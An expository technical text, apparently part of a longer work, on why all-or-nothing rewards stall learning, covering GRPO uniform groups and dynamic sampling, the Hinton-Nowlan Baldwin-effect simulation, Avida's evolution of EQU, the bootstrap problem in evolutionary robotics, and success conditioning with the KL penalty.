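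Zhu and colleagues use the 50% target to decide how much of an earlier attempt to replay before the policy continues it. They explicitly don't claim that a whole curriculum should consist of tasks with a 50% pass rate, and the calculations don't prove that. The four quantities describe the verdicts, but the effect of an update also depends on how the policy's parameters produce its responses. For the 20-switch lock, the average push p(1 − q) is largest at a pass rate of about 38%. The calculations also cover only one task at one moment, so they don't measure whether learning that task helps with others, or whether a rare success on a harder task would be worth more later.

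### Measurements from training runs

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, 2026) counted uniform groups while training LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model. They sampled four responses for each of 200 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems. Over the course of training, 83% of responses earned no reward and 74% of groups had zero advantage. The run spent about 600 steps in what they call a zero-reward phase, but eventually reached a training accuracy of about 0.4.

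If every response had the same 17% chance of success, only about 47% of groups would have been uniform. The actual figure was 74%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks or periods of training. An average pass rate can therefore hide many tasks that give no signal.

Uniform groups are also common in runs that learn well. Zhu and colleagues report baseline runs with eight attempts per task. In the software-repair runs, an average of 25.9 of the 64 groups in a batch were mixed for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 30.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model. For two smaller models training on mathematics, the averages were 66.0 and 61.0 out of 128, even though the researchers had removed problems that one of the models already solved at least 75% of the time. In each run, roughly half the groups or more were uniform and so contributed nothing.

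Clay and colleagues tested how low the starting pass rate can be for a model to still learn, using their task of producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pass rate. A policy that starts at 0.5% could still learn, since it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Whether it does depends partly on how many attempts the run includes, and on whether the policy keeps its initial rate long enough for successes to accumulate.

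Verma's book describes training runs, several of them failures, on one or a few graphics processors. In the first serious run, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The reward was all-or-nothing and the base model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group failed. Verma blames the choice of task and the lack of easier tasks to start with. Verma now advises scoring a sample of groups before a long run to check that some contain both successes and failures, and deciding in advance when to stop if none do.

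A later run looked almost as bad, with zero reward and zero loss on about 70% of steps. Verma was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, and had drafted the decision to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning from them. A run can therefore have many zero-gradient steps without having stalled, as long as groups with both successes and failures keep appearing. Verma recommends recording the shares of all-failure and all-success groups separately, because a high share of all-failure groups means the tasks should be easier, and a high share of all-success groups means they should be harder.

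### A stalled SWE-bench run

Verma's attempt to train a model on SWE-bench, the collection of software repairs described earlier, failed in a more complicated way. The 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 tasks by running commands in an isolated computer environment. In the first version, it earned an all-or-nothing reward for passing the repository's tests. Within 30 training steps, its *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

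Verma attributes the model's shift to short, safe outputs to how rarely it could succeed. This can't fully explain the shift, because a group in which every attempt fails gives zero advantage and so doesn't favour short outputs over long ones. The reward could have favoured short outputs only through the few groups with both successes and failures, where chance features of a rare success also become more probable. The run had no KL penalty to pull the model back. Verma did not run the controlled comparison that would establish the cause.

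Five further versions made the training more stable by limiting how quickly the model's choices could narrow, lowering the learning rate and adding a KL penalty. They also gave partial credit for signs of activity, such as running commands or producing a code change. The model no longer collapsed, but by step 146 its average reward was about 0.18, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

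The final version therefore had a different problem from the 156 steps at zero. Partial credit made scores differ within a group, so the advantages weren't zero, but the differences reflected activity more than successful repair. Verma also blames the small number of tasks and the difficulty of whole-repository repairs for a model of this size. The book presents the failure as specific to this set-up, and one series of runs can't support a broader claim.

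### One verdict for every token

A second problem remains even when some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish a decisive step from routine algebra or a mistake. In DAPO, a single attempt could be up to 20,480 tokens long.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts at the same problem. Both begin with the same two correct steps, but one reaches the right answer and the other makes an error at step three. The update reinforces the shared steps in the successful attempt and penalizes them in the failed one. In a group of these two attempts, the advantages are 1 and −1, so if the loss weights every token equally, the effects on the shared steps cancel completely. The update then changes only the probabilities of the later steps.

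With more attempts, a good opening can still receive positive credit overall. Suppose four of eight attempts start well and three of them succeed, while the other four start badly and all fail. Each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77. The good opening's total is 3 × 1.29 − 0.77, about 3.1, and the bad opening's is −3.1. Averaging over many attempts therefore tends to credit useful openings correctly, but only with enough attempts and enough successes.

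The update can also penalize a promising approach that hasn't yet produced a success. In another example from Liu and colleagues, one attempt solves a problem, and a second takes a different approach that starts correctly but has an error near the end. The update makes every step of the second attempt less probable, including the correct ones.

Failed attempts often contain correct steps. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 incorrect responses from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also had the model make 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. For eight problems on which all 32 attempts had failed, the model found a correct answer when it continued from the correct opening of one of its failures. This comparison favors the openings, because the model made 32 further attempts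 from each one and so had many more chances to succeed. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding the correct opening directly, a form of step-level reward.

### What discarding uniform groups repairs

DAPO introduced *dynamic sampling*, in which the system samples a group of attempts for each task and discards the groups where all attempts succeed or all fail. It keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups, then updates the policy.

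Dynamic sampling helps because groups whose attempts all earn the same reward dilute the update. If 400 of 512 groups have zero advantage, only the other 112 contribute to the batch average, which makes the update smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling also keeps the number of contributing groups constant during training. DAPO reports that the share of tasks with all attempts correct kept rising, so an unfiltered batch would have contained fewer and fewer contributing groups.

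DAPO's main experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model on batches of 512 problems, with 16 responses per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME competition. Four changes to GRPO raised the score to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Each score is an average over 32 evaluations, which reduces evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its eight-point gain might have been larger or smaller if the changes had been added in a different order.

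In a less favourable result, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at about step 75, and that a run with dynamic sampling then improved less than one without it. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove the correct responses to a question and leave only worse ones to compare. But DAPO's rule drops whole groups and never removes the correct responses from a mixed group. Either the experiment used a different rule or the explanation is wrong, though the measured difference could still be real.

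Discarded groups also use computing time. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 are mixed, so the system must generate roughly 107 attempts for every group of 16 it keeps. DAPO reports that training still reached the same performance sooner than it did without discarding. It argues that the extra sampling needn't slow training much, because in the type of system it uses, a few very long responses take up most of the generation time. That argument is weaker if nearly all groups are uniform. If no task ever produces a success, the batch never fills.

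Dynamic sampling doesn't make hard tasks easier to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for using the same group size for every task, which discards most groups from hard tasks and concentrates training on tasks of medium difficulty. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.01, the other half have a pass rate of 0.5, and each group has eight attempts, the hard half supplies only about 7% of the batch after filtering. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing anyway, so the filter neither causes nor corrects this imbalance.

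Reinforce-Ada instead gives harder tasks more attempts. This makes a mixed group more likely, but a task with pass rate p still takes an average of 1/p attempts to produce a success, or 1,000 attempts when p is 0.001. Neither method deals with the lopsided groups that remain. Zhu and colleagues found that on software tasks, many groups that survived filtering had only one success or only one failure in eight attempts, so they gave few comparisons between a success and a failure.

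## What evolves when intermediate functions earn nothing

An evolutionary search, like a policy-gradient run, stalls when every candidate scores 0. Two well-known computer experiments tested the effect of giving incomplete solutions some value. In 1987, simulated organisms could make up for missing genes by learning. In 2003, small computer programs were rewarded for functions simpler than the one the researchers were studying.

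### A network that works only when complete

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes an organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections. The network helps the organism reproduce only if all 20 are right, so the problem has the same structure as the 20-switch lock. Each connection is controlled by one gene, which can fix it as present, fix it as absent, or leave a switch for the organism to set by learning. To learn, the organism sets all its switches at random on each trial and keeps the settings if the whole network is right. Its offspring inherit its genes but not the settings it learned.

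Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and gives its parameters. There are 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 learning trials. At the start, each gene is right with probability 0.25, wrong with probability 0.25 and left to learning with probability 0.5. An organism that first succeeds on trial g has a fitness of

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - g)}{1000},$$

which is close to 20 for an immediate success and 1 for an organism that never succeeds. Each offspring takes some genes from each of two parents, and there is no mutation.

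Each trial is all-or-nothing, but an organism's fitness is graded because it depends on how soon the organism succeeds. An organism with no wrong genes and q genes left to learning has a pass rate of $2^{-q}$ per trial, while any wrong gene reduces the pass rate to 0. The expected fitness values in the next table come from *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993), a later analysis of the same model.

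| Genes left to learning (no wrong genes) | Average trials needed | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | almost 100% | 19.8 |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

An organism with 15 right genes and five left to learning therefore does almost as well as one with all 20 right, while one with 19 right genes and one wrong gene gets the minimum fitness. Learning raises the fitness of an organism with an incomplete set of right genes, as long as the other genes are undecided rather than wrong. Hinton and Nowlan describe the result as a zone of increased fitness around the good network. They compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

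Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896, as did Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Learning can steer evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Organisms that more easily learn a useful trait leave more offspring, and over many generations genes can come to specify what earlier generations had to learn.

### What learning saves

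Few organisms start inside the zone, because the probability that a starting genome has no wrong gene is only $0.75^{20}$, or about 3 in 1,000. In those genomes, learning must set two thirds of the genes on average, or about 13 of 20. With 13 undecided genes, the chance of finding the right network in 1,000 trials is only 11%. Averaged over all possible numbers of undecided genes, learning finds the right network in about 18% of these genomes. A starting population of 1,000 therefore contains 0.56 successful organisms on average.

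Belew gives a higher figure, about two per 1,000, and reports that the simulations agreed with it. That figure matches a calculation that assumes every genome without a wrong gene has exactly ten undecided genes, the average for the whole population. Genomes without wrong genes average more than ten, so the estimate is too high. A replication by Imada with 1,024 organisms supports the lower figure. Only one of its 100 runs had more than two successful organisms in the first generation. About 32 such runs would be expected if the average were two, and about two if the lower figure were right.

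At the starting frequencies, an average of 0.56 per 1,000 organisms succeed with learning, or about one in 1,800, compared with one in 1,048,576 without it. Hinton and Nowlan report that their evolutionary search never solved the problem without learning.

The saving disappears if one counts trials instead of organisms. On any trial in the first generation, a given connection is right half the time, either because the gene is right or because the organism guessed correctly. Each trial therefore has the same one-in-1,048,576 chance of success as a blind guess. The 1,800 organisms make up to 1.8 million trials, somewhat more than blind guessing needs, because the same few organisms would make many of the successful trials. Imada likewise found that learning greatly reduced the number of organisms needed but left the number of points visited about the same as in random search.

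This doesn't contradict Hinton and Nowlan, who claim that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as a whole new organism while using far fewer resources. Their argument depends on that difference. For an engineer whose simulated trials all use the same resources, learning by guesswork is no quicker at finding the solution. Imada also asks why evolution should continue once learning has found it, and cites Rob Mills and Richard Watson's reply that the model is of biological interest and was never meant to offer an engineering advantage.

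Evolution makes success more reliable. The first organism to succeed usually has about ten undecided genes and happens to guess them correctly. After selection, most organisms have a few undecided genes and succeed within a few dozen trials.

### Why mating destroys a solution that learning can protect

The right genome can be lost when the organism that has it mates. Suppose the organism passes on ten of its genes and a random partner supplies the other ten. Without learning, every gene is either right or wrong, so the partner's ten are all right only one time in 1,024. With learning, some genes can be left unset, so the partner's ten include no wrong gene about one time in 18, and the offspring may then be able to learn the unset ones. Hinton and Nowlan state that a solution spreads only if each good genome has, on average, at least one good descendant in the next generation. In their example,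 the expected number is below 1 without learning and above 1 with it.

Sexual reproduction is part of the problem. Belew cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who pointed out that, without learning, an asexual population would do better because an organism that copies itself passes on the whole solution. Both kinds of population would still take a very long time to find the solution.

Even with learning, the solution spreads slowly at first. Belew divides the run into four phases. In the first, a few organisms succeed in each generation, but they mostly mate with unsuccessful ones and their offspring inherit wrong genes, so gene frequencies hardly change. The second begins when two successful organisms mate and have offspring without wrong genes. These offspring are much fitter than the rest, so they multiply, and within a few generations right genes replace the wrong ones. In the third,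 right genes also replace many of the genes left to learning, and average fitness rises most. In the fourth, the population changes very little.

That first mating between successful organisms happens at widely different times from run to run. Belew's five runs, which differed only in their random numbers, began and ended alike but took off in different generations. Starting with 31% wrong genes instead of 25% delayed the take-off considerably. Someone who stopped a run during the first phase might conclude that learning had no effect.

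### Why the last genes stay learned

Evolution doesn't completely replace learning with correct genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that a few trials are nearly always enough to learn the last few connections, so there is little selection pressure to specify them genetically. With three undecided genes, for example, an organism needs an average of eight of its 1,000 trials and loses less than 1% of the maximum fitness.

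The share of genes that remain undecided depends on the version of the model. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that in the original, about 45% of genes were undecided and 55% were correct after about 20 generations. In Belew's replication, the undecided share settled at about 30%, and in Harvey's 20 runs it was between 6% and 20% after 500 generations. Harvey could not explain the original 45%, but suggests that a quirk of the program or a loosely hand-drawn graph may have produced it.

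Belew argued that the undecided genes would eventually disappear, but that selection was too weak to remove them noticeably fast. An organism with five undecided genes has a fitness advantage of only about 3% over one with six. Harvey shows that the undecided genes often can't disappear at all. In 19 of the 20 runs, the final population had at least one position where every organism had an undecided gene, and without mutation the right gene could not return there.

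Two processes cause this. When the first successful organism appears, its descendants multiply so quickly that within about ten generations half or more of all the genes in the population typically come from it. Its undecided genes spread along with its right ones, which population geneticists call *hitch-hiking*. Then *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, leaves every organism with the undecided gene at some positions. Replacing the last undecided gene would raise fitness by only about 0.2%, which is too little for selection to prevent this reliably in a population of 1,000.

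### The limits of the model

In the luckiest run of Imada's replication, which started with four successful organisms, their number grew to between 300 and 400 and then fell suddenly to one or none. Imada doesn't explain the collapse, but two differences from the original model could matter. The replication gave failures a fitness of 0 instead of 1, so only successful organisms could reproduce, and it mutated each gene with a probability of 0.05, or about one gene per offspring. Belew found that low mutation rates had little effect on the original model but that a very high rate of 0.2 disrupted the search entirely.

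The model also assumes that each organism has its own verifier, meaning that it can recognise when its network is right. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that learning requires this ability, and that it must therefore have evolved first. They also say that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no good path to follow, and that nobody knows how often natural evolution faces such problems.

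Imada tried a more direct method, letting organisms copy some of their successful settings back into their genes, and showed a run where this worked. Copying settings back is easy here because each gene controls one connection. Hinton and Nowlan argue that in general it would be very hard to compute which genetic changes would reproduce a learned trait, because a trait depends on many genes and a long process of development.

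Cooperation, like learning, can give incomplete genomes some value. In Houghton's version, which replaces learning with cooperation, 1,024 organisms have only right and wrong genes, with 30% right at the start, and form random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the right version. Initially, about one group in 256 succeeds, and its members are then far more likely to become parents. The average number of right genes rises quickly from six to 16 and then slowly towards 20. The slowdown resembles the persistence of learned genes, because with 16 right genes per organism, a group already succeeds 97% of the time. Without cooperation, the same search makes no progress.

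### Evolving a logic function in Avida

Learning and cooperation give value to an incomplete solution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested another possibility, that parts of a solution are useful for something else. They used Avida, a software system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a sequence built from 26 possible instructions. The ancestor had 50 instructions. It used 15 of them to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing.

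A program can earn extra energy, and so run and reproduce faster, by performing logic operations on strings of 32 bits. The most difficult of the nine rewarded operations is EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic. It returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five uses of nand, plus other instructions that read, move and output the data. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions.

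Performing an operation multiplies a program's energy by a factor that doubles with each additional nand the operation requires, from 2 for the two simplest operations to 32 for EQU. A program earns each reward only once. Each reward is all-or-nothing, because one wrong bit in the 32-bit output earns nothing, but a program that fails at EQU may still earn a reward for a simpler operation.

Lenski and colleagues varied which functions they rewarded in populations of 3,600 programs. Each population began as copies of one ancestor and evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 ancestral generations.

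| Functions that earn a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 sets of rewards, one for each simpler function or pair of them left out, with ten populations per set. EQU evolved in at least one population under every set, so no single function or pair was indispensable. The drop from 46% to 34% is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.08).

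The result when only EQU was rewarded is much clearer (p < 0.00000001). All 50 populations failed to evolve it, even though they tested more genomes than the populations rewarded for every function. They averaged 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. Both figures are tiny next to the roughly $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of 50 instructions. Zero successes in 50 doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve this way. If the true success rate were 5%, 50 failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time. The experiment also didn't test any set of rewards that left out three to seven of the simpler functions.

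### What the evolved programs looked like

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population. Its line of descent reached EQU after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step was a single mutation, but when the researchers disabled the resulting program's 60 instructions one at a time, they found that 35 were necessary for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Nearly all the necessary instructions were therefore in place before EQU existed, and selection had kept many of them because the simpler functions needed them.

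The 23 successful populations found different solutions. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, in genomes of 49 to 356 instructions. It depended on 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. The count of 17 is too low, because that program contained some redundant code and disabling one instruction at a time missed part of what it used. The count therefore doesn't show that the program used fewer instructions than the hand-written version, which has 19. The parents of the first EQU programs performed four to eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one parent.

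The mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function in 20 of the 23 populations, and in 20 it would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. New complex functions evolved largely by reusing the parts that had performed older ones.

Some routes to EQU also included mutations that lowered fitness. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before EQU disabled one of the simpler functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried that genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on the harmful mutation. The same was true in two other populations. A search that rejected every drop in fitness would have missed those routes, though it might have found others.

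In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) find the harmful steps less surprising than they look. The programs reproduce asexually, so a harmful mutation stays with a helpful one that follows it. Mutations are also frequent. If a first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s, its carriers persist for about 1/s generations, so a second mutation with rate μ has about a μ/s chance of occurring in time. With Avida's rate of 0.0025 errors per instruction and a first mutation that halves fitness, that chance is one in 200. Barton and Zuidema note that most real organisms have much lower mutation rates at each gene, so evolution would seldom take such routes.

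### Did the rewards stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function when related, simpler functions were also useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin argued that complex organs develop through intermediate forms that are useful in themselves, sometimes for other purposes. Results from the populations that earned nothing for simpler functions confirm that the intermediate rewards mattered.

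Most of the EQU programs stopped performing EQU when they lost any one of many instructions, yet they evolved in steps of one or two mutations. This is a good answer to critics who say that mutation and selection can't build a function with dozens of interdependent parts. The researchers didn't specify the steps; they rewarded outputs, regardless of which instructions a program used. They also didn't pick the simpler functions to form a path to EQU, since the nine rewards cover every logic operation on one or two inputs except the trivial one of repeating an input.

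The reply is weaker as evidence about nature, because the researchers still decided to reward simpler functions and to double the reward for each additional nand. Barton and Zuidema emphasise that EQU depended on a series of fit steps that the reward system allowed. A simulation with rewards chosen in advance can't show whether a particular organ had useful precursors. The experiment does show that rewarding simpler functions can make a hard function reachable, but an engineer with a new problem still has to find simpler functions that share parts with the solution.

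### The bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics

Engineers who evolve robot controllers face that difficulty. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, survey work in which a program breeds controllers, often small neural networks, and tests each one in a real or simulated robot. In one of their examples, a robot must find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest. The simplest fitness function counts the objects at the nest when time runs out. A random controller has almost no chance of delivering even one, so the whole first generation scores 0 and selection can't begin. Researchers call this the *bootstrap problem*.

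Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions by how much of the designer's knowledge about the solution they contain.

| Type | What earns a higher score | Designer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching a set of known correct outputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to help | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability first, then more complex ones | Moderate to high |
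| Tailored | Progress on the task, often combined with chosen behaviours | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in surroundings that become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Outperforming other robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The final result, however the robot achieves it | Very low |

For example, a behavioural function for avoiding obstacles might give points for turning when the front sensors detect something close. The robot then learns the designer's method of avoiding obstacles. An aggregate function would only count collisions, so the robot could learn any method that avoids them.

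An aggregate function need not be all-or-nothing. Several projects in the survey evolved walking robots and scored only the distance covered. Almost any leg movement shifts the robot a little, so some controllers score higher than others even in the first generation. One six-legged robot evolved a working gait in 23 generations with only 30 controllers. The bootstrap problem appears when every controller scores zero, as in the nest task, and it becomes more likely as a task requires more sequential steps.

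Scoring only the result doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In one project that evolved robots' bodies as well as their controllers, a robot could gain distance at the start just by falling over, so the researchers let each robot settle before measuring its distance. Nelson and colleagues count this small correction as knowledge supplied by the designer too.

### What detailed fitness functions cost

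Researchers usually get around the bootstrap problem by scoring progress as well as success. One project in the survey had a robot push objects to a goal area. Its fitness function rewarded delivering an object, moving it at all and seeing the goal, and penalized extra moves, extra turns and losing sight of the goal. A controller can score well on several of these terms before it delivers anything, but each term depends on the designer's guess about how a good solution works.

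Even a simple term such as distance to the goal assumes that a robot closer to the goal in a straight line has less far to travel. Nelson and colleagues point out that in a building with many walls, a robot near a light may be a long way from it by any usable route. The assumption isn't always harmful, though. In another surveyed project, researchers evolved a robot to find a light among obstacles that hid it from view, and scored only the robot's final distance from the light. The best controller reached the light in all 15 tests on the real robot.

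Nelson and colleagues conclude that behavioural and incremental functions mostly optimise strategies that people have already designed, and that complex new behaviour will need some form of aggregate selection. The evidence for this is limited, because the projects they surveyed used different robots and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the fitness function. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers rarely publish failures. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four simpler ones and came from four projects. Three of these used fitness functions with little built-in knowledge, while the fourth used one that favoured a solution the designers already had in mind. This suggests that open-ended scoring can work, but four projects are too few to show that it works better.

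Designers may be able to reduce the trade-off by rewarding useful intermediate results, which constrains the solution less than rewarding particular methods. Avida's nine rewards depend only on what a program outputs, so each is an aggregate reward in the survey's sense, and the evolved programs varied widely in design. For the nest robot, a designer might reward moving any object closer to the nest but not the direction the robot faces. The designer still has to know which results are steps towards the goal.

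Other researchers limit how long the designer's hints affect scoring. One project in the survey had teams of robots compete to find each other's goal in a maze. If any controller in the population won a game, the system scored the whole population on wins, draws and losses. If none did, it scored the distance each robot travelled, less penalties for getting stuck or giving its motors impossible commands. Distance therefore guided the search at first, and game results replaced it as soon as they differed between controllers. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with ones people had written for the same game.

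Competition then kept the task from becoming too easy, because each controller's opponents were also improving. Competition can also make progress hard to see. In a project where predator robots evolved to catch prey robots, both populations became fairly competent within 25 generations, and then their performance rose and fell in cycles. The researchers reduced the cycling by also testing robots against the best opponents from earlier generations.

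Another method keeps the hints separate from the main score. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* recommends giving the search several objectives at once, including auxiliary ones that guide its early phases. Such a search typically keeps a controller unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The designer doesn't have to weigh distance against deliveries in advance, and a controller that delivers an object by an unexpected route can survive even if it scores badly on the hints.

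## Why the solutions found are those the searcher already tended to produce

Most tasks have many solutions. For example, there are countless correct programs for sorting a list, and the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU did so with different designs. An all-or-nothing reward gives every solution a 1 and every failure a 0, so it doesn't rank the solutions or the failures among themselves. Which solution a search settles on therefore often depends on how readily the search produced each one before the reward had any effect.

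A policy's average reward is its pass rate. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a pass rate of 1, and so does one that gives a thousand different correct answers equally often. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an objective based only on the reward gives no reason to prefer either policy.

### The nearest policy that always succeeds

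Suppose a base model gives output y with probability a(y), and its pass rate is $A_1$, the total probability of all correct outputs. Removing the incorrect outputs and rescaling the rest gives what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*:

$$p_*(y) = \begin{cases} a(y)/A_1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every correct output is divided by the same number, so an output that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely.

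The filtered model is also the closest perfect policy to the base model, if distance means the *KL divergence*, $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$. The proof is short. If q produces only correct outputs, then $a(y) = A_1\, p_*(y)$ for everything it produces, and

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{A_1\, p_*(y)} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_*) + \log \frac{1}{A_1}.$$

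The last term is the same for every such q, and the other is zero only when q is the filtered model.

Dymetman's example has five possible outputs with base probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and only the first three are correct. The base model's pass rate is 0.5, so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Its divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69. A policy that always gave the second output would also have a perfect pass rate, but its divergence would be 1.51. A policy that always gave the first output would have a divergence of 2.30.

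### Imitating the successes

A simple way to approach the filtered model is to sample many attempts, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. This is *success conditioning*, and it is common in the training of language models, often under the name rejection sampling. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, writes the new policy as the probability of each action given that the attempt later succeeded. By Bayes' rule, that is

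$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where V(s) is the chance of success from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a there. For a language model, the situation is the text so far. If the verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, one exact round produces the filtered model, and further rounds change nothing because everything already succeeds.

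More rounds matter when an action succeeds only some of the time. In Russo's example, two options have success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% and start out equally likely to be chosen. One round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. According to *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026), the probability of an action after k rounds in a one-step task is proportional to its starting probability times its success rate to the power k. The better option in Russo's example therefore takes about 110 rounds to reach a 90% probability of being chosen. Two actions with equal success rates keep their starting ratio of probabilities no matter how many rounds are run.

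Brun and Sun prove that, under fairly general conditions, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took, so an action that starts with zero probability stays there. Rare actions are also hard to make much more likely, at least in a single round. Russo shows that each round makes the best update available within a limit on how far the policy may move, measured by the χ² divergence, which grows sharply when a rare action becomes much more likely. Raising an action's probability from one in four to one in two adds 0.25 to this distance, while raising it from one in 1,000 to one in two adds about 249. Russo regards the method as cautious. Done exactly, it never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy.

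### Why the likelier solution pulls ahead

Policy-gradient training can narrow the choice further than success conditioning does. Take the simplest possible policy, a softmax with one parameter $\theta_i$ for each output, so that $p_i = e^{\theta_i}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the pass rate is $V = \sum_i r_i p_i$, and its gradient is

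$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - V).$$

Training in very small steps moves each parameter at this rate. For two correct outputs, $\log(p_1/p_2) = \theta_1 - \theta_2$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1(1-V) - p_2(1-V) = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - V).$$

If output 1 is the more likely of the two, the right-hand side is positive and output 1's lead grows. Both outputs earn the same reward, but the policy samples output 1 more often, so more updates raise its probability. The lead stops growing only when the pass rate reaches 1.

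These equations also determine the end point. For every correct output, $e^{-\theta_i}$ falls at the same rate, $(1-V)/Z$. It starts lowest for the likeliest correct output, so that output's parameter grows without limit while those of the other correct outputs stay finite. In the limit, that output has all the probability. The next table applies this to Dymetman's example.

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Pass rate |
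|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Gradient training, part-way | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 90% |
| Gradient training, later | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 99% |
| Gradient training, later still | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| Gradient training, in the limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Output 2 began only slightly ahead of output 3. Even an exact tie wouldn't last in a real run. Training uses random samples, so one of the tied outputs gets ahead by luck, and then the formula applies.

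The exact figures don't apply to a language model, because it doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, and raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others. The underlying cause still applies, because GRPO also gives every success in a group the same advantage and reinforces only the successes it samples. Liu and colleagues likewise think that rewards for the final outcome tend to sharpen a policy too much around the correct solutions it has sampled.

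### What the KL penalty does

The usual protection against this narrowing is the KL penalty. The objective becomes the average reward minus $\beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$p_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

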